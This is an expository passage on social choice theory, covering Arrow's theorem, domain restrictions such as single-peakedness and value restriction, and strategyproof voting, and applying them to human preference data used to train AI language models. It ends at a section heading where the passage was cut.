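# Domain restrictions that escape impossibility theorems, and whether AI preference data satisfies them

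## Impossibility theorems and the inputs they assume

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule of a certain kind can satisfy all of a given set of requirements. The best-known example comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a single ranking or decision. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a few conditions that each look modest.

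Such a proof also depends on an assumption about inputs. Every rule has a domain, the set of inputs for which it must give an answer, and the contradiction typically arises only when the domain includes every possible input. A domain restriction is a condition on the inputs under which some rule can meet all the requirements. Economists have studied such restrictions since the 1940s, mostly with voters in mind. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because they train language models on the judgements of many people who disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats that training as an implicit social choice.

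### Condorcet's paradox

The Marquis de Condorcet published the simplest case of the trouble in 1785. Three voters rank three options, A, B and C:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A list like this, with one ranking for each voter over the same alternatives, is a profile. Suppose the group compares the alternatives two at a time and lets the majority decide. Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A. The majority relation places one alternative above another when more voters prefer it, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle. The group has no coherent ranking even though every voter does. There is also no Condorcet winner, which is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise comparison.

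Because of the cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example concerns one method, and a better method might exist. Arrow approached the question from the other end: he wrote down what any acceptable method should do and asked which methods do it. The modern statement, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), starts from a fixed set X of alternatives and a fixed, finite group of people numbered 1 to n. Person i has a relation Rᵢ, where xRᵢy means that i likes x at least as much as y, and xPᵢy means that i strictly prefers x. Each Rᵢ is a weak ordering: it compares every two alternatives, it is transitive, and it allows ties. A rule f turns each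 profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ in its domain into a social preference, whose strict part is P. Arrow's conditions on f are these:

- Unrestricted domain: f gives an answer for any combination of rankings whatever. In symbols, the domain of f contains every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of weak orderings of X.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. For every profile in the domain, f⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ is a weak ordering of X.
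- Weak Pareto: the group respects unanimity. If xPᵢy for every i, then xPy.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social comparison of x and y depends on people's preferences between x and y, and on no other preferences. If every person ranks x against y in the same way in two profiles, then f ranks x against y in the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences always prevail. There is no person d such that, for all x and y and every profile in the domain, xP_d y implies xPy.

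Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two alternatives, no f satisfies all five conditions. This list is a later, simplified version of the original. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the 1950 paper had two other conditions, positive association of social and individual values and citizens' sovereignty, where the second edition of Arrow's book has unanimity.

Majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering, which fails on profiles such as Condorcet's. It returns a result for any profile. If everyone prefers x to y, then so does a majority, which gives weak Pareto. Majority rule compares x with y using only voters' preferences between those two, which gives independence. With three voters, nobody is a dictator, because the other two can always outvote any one of them.

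Other methods repair that failure by giving up another condition. A rule that copies one chosen person's ranking satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. The Borda count always produces a ranking but breaks independence. With three options, it gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In Condorcet's profile, each option scores three points, so all three tie. Suppose the voters instead hold the rankings BAC, CAB and BCA. No voter has changed position on A against C, but C now has three points and A has two, so the group prefers C. The result between A and C changed only because of where voters ranked B.

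### The general form of an escape

How much Arrow's theorem matters in a given case depends on whether the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations, or profiles. The unrestricted domain condition requires the rule to give a result for every profile. Arrow defended this condition on the grounds that someone who chooses the rule before learning anything about people's preferences cannot exclude any profile. But he did not think the condition was always reasonable. If people are dividing a pie and each is known to care only about the size of their own slice, the rule does not need to handle people who prefer a smaller one.

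A set of requirements C is inconsistent over a domain D when no rule defined on the whole of D satisfies every requirement in C. C may still be consistent over a domain D′ that contains only some of the inputs in D. Social ordering, weak Pareto and independence are all claims about every profile, or every pair of profiles, in the domain, so removing profiles can only make them easier to satisfy.

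On the domain of profiles where at least two of three voters have the same strict ranking, pairwise majority voting returns the shared ranking. It therefore satisfies social ordering, weak Pareto and independence, and nobody is a dictator, because each voter is in the minority in some profiles. This kind of escape does not require any two voters to agree completely. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a looser condition, single-peakedness, under which the options lie on one line and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite.

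Unlike the other conditions, non-dictatorship becomes harder to satisfy as the domain shrinks, because there are fewer profiles in which a would-be dictator can lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a committee member who has no views of his own and always adopts his neighbour's. On a committee of three he is never outvoted, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only follows. A useful restriction must therefore exclude enough profiles to prevent cycles but keep enough that every voter loses in at least one.

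Many domain restrictions do not remove the impossibility. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, trace a long series of such results back to Arrow's own chapters on the subject. The central notion is a free triple, which is a set of three alternatives that every person may rank in any order. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1979 that if everyone has the same set of admissible rankings, and chains of free triples connect any two pairs of alternatives, then any rule that satisfies independence and weak Pareto has a dictator. Assuming that people are selfish is not enough of a restriction either when there are several goods to distribute. A selfish person can still rank three bundles in any order if each has more of one good and less of another, and Barberà and colleagues report that the dictatorship result holds in a wide range of such economies.

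Two theorems from outside voting, one about risk scores and one about the ethics of creating people, have the same form. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores predicting an outcome can satisfy both calibration within each group and a generalised form of error-rate balance between groups only if the groups have equal base rates (equal shares of people with the outcome) or prediction is perfect. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves that no ordering of all possible populations satisfies five conditions. Two of the conditions compare additions of different numbers of lives, so the smaller domain to examine is the one where every outcome contains the same number of people.

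### Profiles and permitted rankings

A restriction can apply to a whole profile or to the rankings that each voter may hold. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) defines a domain restriction as a set of profiles. Much of the older literature used the term for a set L of permitted rankings from which each voter picks independently, so that the domain is Lⁿ, every profile that n voters can form out of L. The first definition is broader. For example, if a domain requires two of three voters to agree, each voter may still hold any strict ranking and only the combination is limited, so no set of permitted rankings describes the domain.

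A set of collected rankings is one profile. An analyst can check whether that profile has a given structure, but the check does not establish which rankings another group of people might submit.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a decision-maker who only ever handles one profile, because its independence condition compares one profile with another. But that one profile may itself contain a cycle. In 1976, Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, also proved single-profile versions of the theorem. These replace independence with the condition that if people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, the group must treat the two pairs alike. That condition is easy to reject, since it forbids the group to consider anything about the options apart from who prefers which. The stronger reason for caution about relying on the single-profile case is that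 an organisation that applies its procedure to new people or new questions is dealing with many profiles again.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Many restrictions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority. Elkind and colleagues show that if no three voters rank any three options in the pattern of Condorcet's paradox, and the number of voters is odd, the majority relation is transitive. But the majority relation can also be transitive when the pattern is present. If two more voters with the ranking CAB join Condorcet's three, the pattern remains, but three of the five voters now share that ranking, so the majority relation is C over A over B. Finding the pattern in a data set therefore doesn't prove that the majority relation has a cycle.

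When the restriction instead concerns which rankings are permitted, and the number of voters is odd and at least three, excluding the pattern is both necessary and sufficient to rule out cycles. If the permitted set L contains the three rankings of the paradox, voters can divide among them almost evenly, so some profile in Lⁿ will have a cycle. The condition can therefore be stricter than necessary for existing data, even though it is needed to guarantee that future data will have no cycles.

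### Restrictions found and restrictions imposed

Inputs may satisfy a restriction because of how people happen to think, or because somebody has arranged the task, the options or the participants so that they must. The claim that people dividing a pie are selfish is a hypothesis about those people, and it may be false of another family. A chair who puts only two options to the vote guarantees that a restriction holds. Majority voting over two options never cycles, and Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options.

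Imposing a restriction can remove options that voters prefer or hide their actual preferences. If C is removed from Condorcet's profile, A beats B, although two of the three voters prefer C to A. In one setting that Elkind and colleagues discuss, the line along which the options lie is fixed in advance, and voters must submit rankings that fit it. The submitted rankings will then be single-peaked whatever the voters think, so they are not evidence that the voters' actual preferences are single-peaked.

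### How developers collect preference data for AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure in which these questions arise for AI, turns human judgements into a training signal for a language model. The model receives a prompt x and produces two responses. A human annotator, or rater, judges which is better. After many such judgements, over many prompts and raters, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that assigns to each response y a single number r(x, y). The usual link between the numbers and the judgements is the Bradley–Terry formula, which An and Du give in this form, with y⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other:

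Pr(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another therefore depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. It is 0.5 when the difference is 0, about 0.73 when it is 1 and about 0.88 when it is 2. The developer fits r by adjusting it to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under the formula, then trains the language model to write responses that score well on r. A variant called direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the same judgements, without a separate reward model.

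In social choice terms, the raters are voters and the responses are alternatives. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, argue that training on feedback is literally a form of voting, and that the loss function, the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises, determines the voting rule. Some such rule is needed because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes, raters can give conflicting labels for the same prompt, but the reward model gives each response only one score. Since numerical scores always put the responses in order, Arrow's social ordering condition is always satisfied, and any conflict among the raters has to show up as a violation of another of Arrow's conditions.

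An election ballot may contain a full ranking, whereas a rater who compares two responses reveals a preference over only that pair. Ten responses to a single prompt make 45 pairs, so a developer seldom has anything close to a complete preference profile. Majority preferences cannot cycle over the two options in a single comparison, but the trained model has to choose among all the responses it could write, where cycles are possible.

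## Single-peaked preferences

Under Black's condition, voters like an option less the further it lies along a line from their favourite. This suits choices in which the options differ by amount, such as a tax rate, a price or a thermostat setting. Someone whose ideal income tax rate is 20% will probably prefer 40% to 70%. The condition also suits the length of an AI model's answer, since a rater who wants a short answer will usually prefer a medium one to a long one.

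### The definition

We assume that voters have strict rankings, without ties, and write a ◁ b when a lies to the left of b on the line. A ranking with favourite t is single-peaked on the line if it places b above a whenever b lies between t and a, that is, whenever t ◁ b ◁ a or a ◁ b ◁ t. A profile is single-peaked if there is a line on which every voter's ranking is single-peaked. The definition doesn't restrict how a voter compares options on opposite sides of the favourite, so a rater who likes medium-length answers best may put either short or long answers second.

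Arrow reached the condition independently in 1951 and stated it for three options at a time. In his version, if a ◁ b ◁ c, no voter ranks b below both a and c. The two versions are equivalent. Suppose a voter ranks b below both a and c. The voter's favourite t is then not b, so t lies to one side of b. If t is left of b, then b lies between t and c, yet the voter prefers c to b, which violates the first definition. If t is right of b, the same happens with a. Conversely, if a voter violates the first definition by preferring a to some b that lies between t and a, then b is that voter's last choice among t, b and a. So in a single-peaked profile, every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks last of the three.

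### Why majorities are consistent

Suppose the number of voters, n, is odd. Arrange the voters from left to right by their favourites, and let c be the middle voter's favourite. Take any option a to the left of c. The middle voter and everyone to their right form a majority of (n + 1)/2 voters, whose favourites are at c or further right. For each of them, c is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and a, so they all prefer c to a. The same argument with left and right swapped covers every option to the right of c. The median voter's favourite is therefore the Condorcet winner, a result known as the median voter theorem.

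Repeating the median argument gives the rest of the majority ranking. If we remove c from every ranking, the profile is still single-peaked along the rest of the line, because removing an option doesn't change how anyone ranks the others. The median argument then gives an option that beats every other remaining option. Removing winners one at a time produces a list in which each option beats all those after it, so the majority relation is transitive.

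Arrow's version of the condition gives a shorter proof. Suppose a ◁ b ◁ c and the majority relation has a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter prefers c to a and a to b. That voter ranks b last, which the condition rules out. If the cycle runs the other way, the same argument gives a voter who prefers a to c and c to b, and so also ranks b last.

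Take five raters who compare a short answer (S), a medium one (M) and a long one (L):

| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S | M | L |
| 1 | M | L | S |
| 2 | L | M | S |

On the line S, M, L, the five raters' favourites from left to right are S, S, M, L, L, so the median is M. M beats both S and L by three to two. Three raters also prefer L to S, so the majority ranking is M, L, S, even though M has the fewest first places.

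On single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, because the majority ranking is transitive and majority rule already met the others. Any voter can be outvoted, so there is no dictator. The majority ranking can even differ from every voter's own. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters whose rankings, ABCD, BCDA and CBAD, are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D. The majority ranking is BCAD.

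With an even number of voters, ties can make majority preference intransitive. If two raters rank MSL and two rank LMS, then S ties with L and L ties with M, but all four prefer M to S. Strict majority preferences still never cycle, and every option between the two middle voters' favourites, inclusive, wins or ties each comparison.

Suppose a sixth rater joins the original five with the ranking LSM, preferring both a thorough answer and a quick one to anything in between. Every option is now ranked last by somebody, so no ordering of the options along a line makes all six rankings single-peaked. M ties with both S and L, while L beats S. If a seventh rater joins with the ranking SML, the majorities form a cycle in which S beats M, M beats L and L beats S, each by four to three. Adding a rater with the ranking SLM to the original five would also break single-peakedness, but it could not produce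 a cycle. Nobody would rank S in the middle, so the rankings would still satisfy Sen's weaker condition of value restriction.

### How many rankings qualify

For m options in a fixed order on a line, exactly 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings are single-peaked. We can count them by filling in a ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, because any other option has a neighbour on each side and cannot rank below both. Once that option is removed, the next place up must go to one of the two ends of the remaining line. This gives two choices at each of m − 1 steps, and the one option left takes first place.

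| Options (m) | All strict rankings (m!) | Single-peaked on a given line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

The condition gets stricter as options are added, from mild with three to severe with ten. If five raters each ranked five answers at random, all five rankings would fit a given line about once in 24,000 tries. There are 60 different lines, counting a line and its reverse as one, so the rankings would all fit some line at most about once in 400 tries. A good fit to complete rankings of that size is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

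Small profiles are easier to fit to a line. Any single ranking of m answers is single-peaked on 2ᵐ⁻¹ lines. Two raters' rankings of three answers always fit some line, because at least one answer is ranked last by neither rater and can go in the middle. Pairwise comparisons can reveal a violation in an individual rater only if that rater compares several overlapping pairs.

### Testing a profile

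When no line is given, an analyst has to look for one. Trying every order of ten options would take 1.8 million attempts, but Elkind and colleagues describe a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of voters times the number of options. It builds the line from the outside in. Any option that some voter ranks last must go at an end, so if there are three or more such options, no line fits the rankings. Otherwise the analyst places them, removes them from the rankings and repeats the step with the rest.

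Suppose three voters have the rankings EDBCA, EDCBA and DECAB. A and B are the last choices, so they go at opposite ends. Among C, D and E, everyone ranks C last, so C goes next to A or next to B. If C were next to B, it would lie between B and the first voter's favourite, E, but that voter prefers both to C. C therefore goes next to A, and the line A, C, D, E, B fits all three rankings.

If voters' rankings are not single-peaked on any line, they contain at least one of two small patterns. In the first, some voter ranks each of three options last among the three. Checking for this pattern alone is not enough, because two voters can never produce it, yet their rankings may not fit any line. Barberà and colleagues describe the second pattern, which Ballester and Haeringer identified in 2011. In it, two voters rank three options in opposite orders, and both prefer a fourth option to the middle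 one of those three.

The rankings ADBC and CDBA cannot both be single-peaked on the same line. Single-peakedness requires that no voter rank the middle of any three options last among them. Of A, B and C, the first voter ranks C last and the second ranks A last, so B must lie between A and C. D must lie between them for the same reason. If the line is A, B, D, C, the first voter ranks B below both A and D. If it is A, D, B, C, the second voter ranks B below both D and C. Ballester and Haeringer proved that a profile is single-peaked if it contains neither of two patterns. In one, each of three options is ranked last among the three by some voter. In the other, which this example shows, two voters have opposite orders of three options, and both prefer a fourth option to the one they rank second among the three.

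### Why the median resists manipulation

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, when every profile is possible, a rule that always picks one winner, and under which at least three options can win, is strategyproof only if it has a dictator. Gaertner's handbook survey *Domain restrictions* (2002) singles out single-peakedness as important for both majority voting and strategyproof rules.

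On a fixed line, choosing the median of the reported favourites is strategyproof. A voter whose favourite is the median already gets the best result. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median changes nothing by reporting another point to the left of it. Reporting a point to the right of the median either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further right, which that voter likes less. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to voters whose favourite is to the right of the median.

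A rater can gain by misreporting their preference when the target is the mean. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 100, 200, 300 and 300 words, and a developer sets the target at the mean, 200. A rater who wants 300 words can claim to want 800, which moves the mean to exactly 300. The median would stay at 200 if that rater reported any length above 200.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin studied the strategyproof rules for a fixed line that treat voters equally and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. He showed that these are exactly the rules that take the median of the n reported favourites and n − 1 fixed points, often called phantom voters. If all the phantom voters are at the left end, the rule selects the leftmost favourite. If n is odd and half are at each end, the rule selects the ordinary median. A designer can therefore favour one part of the line without giving anyone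 a reason to lie. Under these rules, it is also impossible for a group of voters to misreport together so that all of them gain.

This stronger protection requires all profiles to be single-peaked on the same line. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), cited by Barberà and colleagues, showed that resistance to manipulation by groups can fail if each profile may be single-peaked on a different line. Even the protection against single voters disappears when actual preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose one of the two raters in the table who like long answers best actually ranks short second and medium last (LSM). The favourites are still S, S, M, L, L, so the median is M, that rater's worst option. By claiming to prefer short answers, the rater makes S the median and gets their second choice instead of their third.

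### Two or more dimensions

Most options differ in several respects. An answer has a length, a tone and a level of technical detail, and a rater may have an ideal for each. The natural extension treats each option as a point in a space, with voters preferring points closer to their ideal. Majority cycles are then possible again. For example, suppose A, B and C are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and three voters have ideals on its sides: one on AB nearer to A, one on BC nearer to B, and one on CA nearer to C. Their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, which produce Condorcet's paradox.

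The problem is worse if every point in the plane is available. Suppose three voters have ideal points that form a triangle. If a proposal is not on the line through two of those points, moving it directly towards that line brings it closer to both, so those two voters support the move. A proposal that no majority wants to change would have to lie on all three such lines, but they have no point in common.

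Charles Plott showed in 1967 that with an odd number of voters, a stable point normally requires one voter's ideal to be at that point and the others to pair off in exactly opposite directions around it. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer points nearer their ideals and no stable point exists, someone who controls the agenda can move the outcome from any point to any other through a series of majority votes.

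Single-peakedness no longer guarantees consistent majorities when its definition is relaxed to allow several lines, because the relaxed condition excludes too few profiles. A common version restricts a voter's ranking of b against a and c only when b lies between them on every line. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with at most four options satisfies this condition with two lines, and every profile with at most sixteen does with three. A two-dimensional map that fits raters' rankings of four answers is therefore not evidence that majorities are consistent.

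Strategyproofness extends better to options that vary on several scales. Suppose the options are all the combinations of levels on these scales, and a voter prefers one option to another if it is at least as close to the voter's ideal on every scale and closer on some. The group can take the median of the reported ideals on each scale separately. Barberà and colleagues explain that no single voter gains by misreporting under this rule, but that it no longer prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together and may choose an option that everyone likes less than another.

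Both losses appear in a small example. One rater wants an answer to include only a worked example, another only a list of caveats, and a third only a summary, but each would rather see all three features than none. Two of the three raters vote against each feature, so the answer includes none of them, although every rater would prefer an answer with all three. If all the raters claimed to want every feature, they would all be better off.

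### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the median on each scale to the training of AI systems. Their paper is theoretical. It supposes k raters, each of whom compares n pairs of responses. A known function φ describes each response a to a prompt s by d numerical features, and rater i values the response at

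rᵢ(s, a) = ⟨θᵢ, φ(s, a)⟩,

the sum of the features multiplied by that rater's weights θᵢ. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater can misreport by labelling as if the weights were different, and does so to influence the trained model's policy, the rule by which it chooses responses. The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, meaning the highest expected reward averaged over the raters.

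Raters can manipulate existing methods that maximise the sum of reported rewards. In one of the paper's examples, rater 1 has weights (1, 0) and rater 2 has (0, 1). Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). With honest reports, a has a total reward of 1 and b has ¾, so the method picks a, which gives rater 1 a reward of ½. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), the total for a falls to ½ and b wins, which gives rater 1 ¾. The paper also constructs cases in which one strategic rater brings welfare close to zero by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

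Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof gives every response its own feature, so that raters' weights can produce any ranking of the responses and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Suppose the method always follows rater 1, who values one response at 1 and another at slightly less, while all the other raters value the second response at 1 and the first at almost nothing. The method picks the first response, which has a total value of about 1, although the second has a total of nearly k.

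The escape is a restriction on what the model can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature levels that policies can achieve fill a box, so that the model can combine any permitted level of one feature with any permitted level of the others. The cases in the proof do not have this property, since choosing one response more often means choosing the others less. Under this assumption, they propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

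1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, to allow for the limited data.
3. For every choice of weights from those sets, one per rater, take the median on each feature separately.
4. Score each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The box makes the features independent. For any weights, the best policy raises each feature with a positive weight to its maximum and lowers each feature with a negative weight to its minimum, so only the signs of the weights matter. With an odd number of raters, the median weight has the sign that most raters report. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature between its two extremes. A rater in the majority already gets the extreme they prefer, while a rater in the minority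 gains nothing by exaggerating and would only enlarge the majority by switching sides. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method is exactly strategyproof in this case.

With real labels, an estimation error can flip a sign, so the guarantee is approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains from misreporting no more than

constant × κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κᵢ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. With honest raters, welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

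constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × C k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second grows with the number of raters. To stop it growing when the number of raters doubles, every rater has to supply about four times as many comparisons.

These bounds assume that rewards are linear in features the developer already knows. They also make the strong assumption that the model can reach every point in the box. If brevity and detail are both features, the model cannot reach some corners, because an answer cannot be as brief as possible and as detailed as possible at once.

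The welfare bound also holds only if the median weight is close to the mean. The proof derives this from a limit on how often extreme weights occur, but that limit does not guarantee it when opinion is skewed. Suppose 60% of a population gives a feature a weight of −1 and 40% gives it +4. The mean is +1, so welfare is highest when the model uses the feature as much as possible, but the algorithm suppresses the feature because the median is −1. Adding raters does not correct the mistake.

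Later work relaxes different parts of this setting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Under its method, a group still does best by naming its true first choice. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues keep linear rewards but drop the box, and they leave aside estimating preferences from noisy labels. They model each query in deployment as a choice between two responses, and show that taking a separate majority vote on every query is strategyproof, as is following the preferences of one person drawn at random.

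## Value restriction and other conditions for consistent majorities

Single-peaked profiles avoid majority cycles because every three options include one that no voter ranks last among the three. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, showed that majorities are also consistent if the three include an option that no voter ranks first, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. His condition, value restriction, allows any of these three cases, and includes single-peakedness and several other early conditions as special cases.

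### Sen's condition

A profile is value-restricted if every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks best of the three, or one that no voter ranks middle, or one that no voter ranks worst. The option and the position may differ between sets.

To see why this prevents cycles, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter prefers A to B and B to C, which gives the ranking ABC. In the same way, some voter has the ranking BCA and another has CAB. Between them, these three voters put each option in each position, so the profile is not value-restricted. The same argument applies to a cycle in the other direction, with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC.

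When the number of voters is odd, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, repeat this step for cycles of any length. With an odd number of voters, the majority relation of a value-restricted profile is therefore transitive. With an even number, ties can make the relation intransitive. Strict majority preferences stay transitive, though, because any group of more than half the voters must also overlap with any group of exactly half.

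The six possible rankings of three options form two patterns, ABC–BCA–CAB and ACB–CBA–BAC, and a cycle needs all three rankings of one pattern. Elsholtz and List show that each form of value restriction excludes exactly one ranking from each pattern:

| | No voter has ACB | No voter has BAC | No voter has CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voter has ABC | A never best | C never worst | B never middle |
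| No voter has BCA | C never middle | B never best | A never worst |
| No voter has CAB | B never worst | A never middle | C never best |

Value restriction therefore holds exactly when Condorcet's pattern is absent. An analyst can test for it by checking every set of three options.

Single-peaked preferences satisfy "never worst" because, of any three options, the one between the other two on the line is never ranked last of the three. The converse fails with four or more options. For example, the rankings ADBC and CDBA satisfy "never worst" for every three options, but no ordering of the options on a line makes both rankings single-peaked.

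### Full answers, partial answers and refusals

Suppose seven raters compare three responses to a request that may be dangerous: a full answer (F), a partial answer (P) and a refusal (R).

| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | F | P | R |
| 1 | F | R | P |
| 1 | R | F | P |
| 3 | R | P | F |

Some raters think the request is harmless and want a full answer, while others want a refusal. Raters in either group may like the partial answer least, because it isn't detailed enough to be useful and may still be unsafe.

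Each response is last for at least one rater, so no line makes the profile single-peaked. But majorities are consistent, because a cycle would need a rater who ranks P first (PRF or PFR), and no rater does. R beats F by four to three and P by five to two, and F beats P by four to three, so the majority ranking is R, F, P. Changing how many raters hold each of these four rankings could change the majority ranking but could not create a cycle.

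A single rater who ranks P best breaks the condition. The ranking PRF completes one pattern, with FPR and RFP, and PFR completes the other, with FRP and RPF. Cycles then become possible, though a single such rater doesn't necessarily cause a cycle.

The four rankings in the table are single-caved, the reverse of single-peaked. Along the line F, P, R, each rater has a least favourite point and, on either side of it, prefers responses that are further away. Residents who want a landfill as far as possible from their homes have single-caved preferences over sites along a road.

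Value restriction also helps against strategic voting. Suppose the rule selects the Condorcet winner, A, and a voter who prefers B to A misreports their preferences to make B win. The majority that prefers A to B doesn't include this voter, so the false report leaves it intact and B cannot become the Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues give this argument for every domain on which a Condorcet winner always exists, which includes value-restricted profiles with an odd number of voters.

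### Options that divide into groups

The "never middle" form of value restriction arises when voters think in categories. The economist Ken-ichi Inada called preferences group-separable if every set of two or more options can be split into two groups so that each voter prefers everything in one group to everything in the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better.

Suppose four raters compare two answers, one plain (A) and one with a warning (W), and two refusals, one curt (C) and one with an explanation (E). Their rankings, from best to worst, are AWEC, WACE, ECAW and CEWA. Every rater prefers both answers to both refusals or the reverse, and each of these groups then splits into single responses. Each response is ranked last by one rater, so the profile is far from single-peaked. Majorities are still consistent when an odd number of raters have rankings of this kind,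 because one majority decides which group ranks higher and another decides the order within each group.

Among any three of these responses, two belong to the same group, and no ranking places the third between them. Group separability requires more than this condition on threes. For example, the rankings ABCD and CADB satisfy "never middle" for every three options, but the four options cannot be split into two groups so that each ranking places one whole group above the other. The weaker "never middle" condition is enough for consistent majorities.

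### Voters who form a line

Single-crossing orders the voters along a line, rather than the options as single-peakedness does. A profile is single-crossing if we can order the voters so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers the first comes before or after everyone who prefers the second. Each pair of options then switches places in the voters' rankings at most once along the line.

The seven raters who compare F, P and R satisfy this condition when listed in the order of the table. The step from FPR to FRP reverses P and R, the step to RFP reverses F and R, and the step to RPF reverses F and P. No pair changes back, so the profile is single-crossing, although it is not single-peaked.

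Condorcet's pattern cannot occur in a single-crossing profile. Each of its three voters disagrees with both others about some pair of alternatives. Whichever voter is in the middle, the ranking of the pair on which that voter disagrees with the others reverses twice across the three voters, and single-crossing allows only one reversal.

With an odd number of voters, the voter in the middle of the line is on the majority side for every pair, so the majority ranking is the same as that voter's ranking. In the example, the fourth of the seven raters has the ranking RFP, which is also the majority ranking. In a single-peaked profile, by contrast, the majority ranking may differ from every voter's ranking.

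### How much the conditions allow

Whether a condition is necessary for consistent majorities depends on what may vary. *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1969) describes the conditions as lists of permitted rankings from which each individual freely chooses. For such lists, value restriction is necessary and sufficient when the rankings are strict and the number of voters is odd and at least three, because it is equivalent to excluding Condorcet's pattern. Single-peakedness, group separability and single-crossing are sufficient but not necessary.

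Elkind and colleagues compare the largest lists that satisfy each condition:

| Options | All strict rankings | Value-restricted | Single-peaked or group-separable | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |

The single-crossing numbers are small because moving from one ranking to the next must reverse at least one pair, and each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs can reverse only once. Value restriction allows more rankings than the other conditions, but with six options, even the largest value-restricted list contains only one-sixteenth of the possible rankings.

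The largest lists mix different forms of value restriction. With four options, one such list has nine rankings: ABCD, ABDC, BACD, BADC, BDAC, BDCA, DBAC, DBCA and DCBA. B is never worst in the two sets of three that contain both A and B, and C is never best in the two that contain both C and D. The eight rankings that are single-peaked on a given line form a smaller list, but adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible, so a list that cannot be extended is not always the largest possible.

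### Ties within rankings

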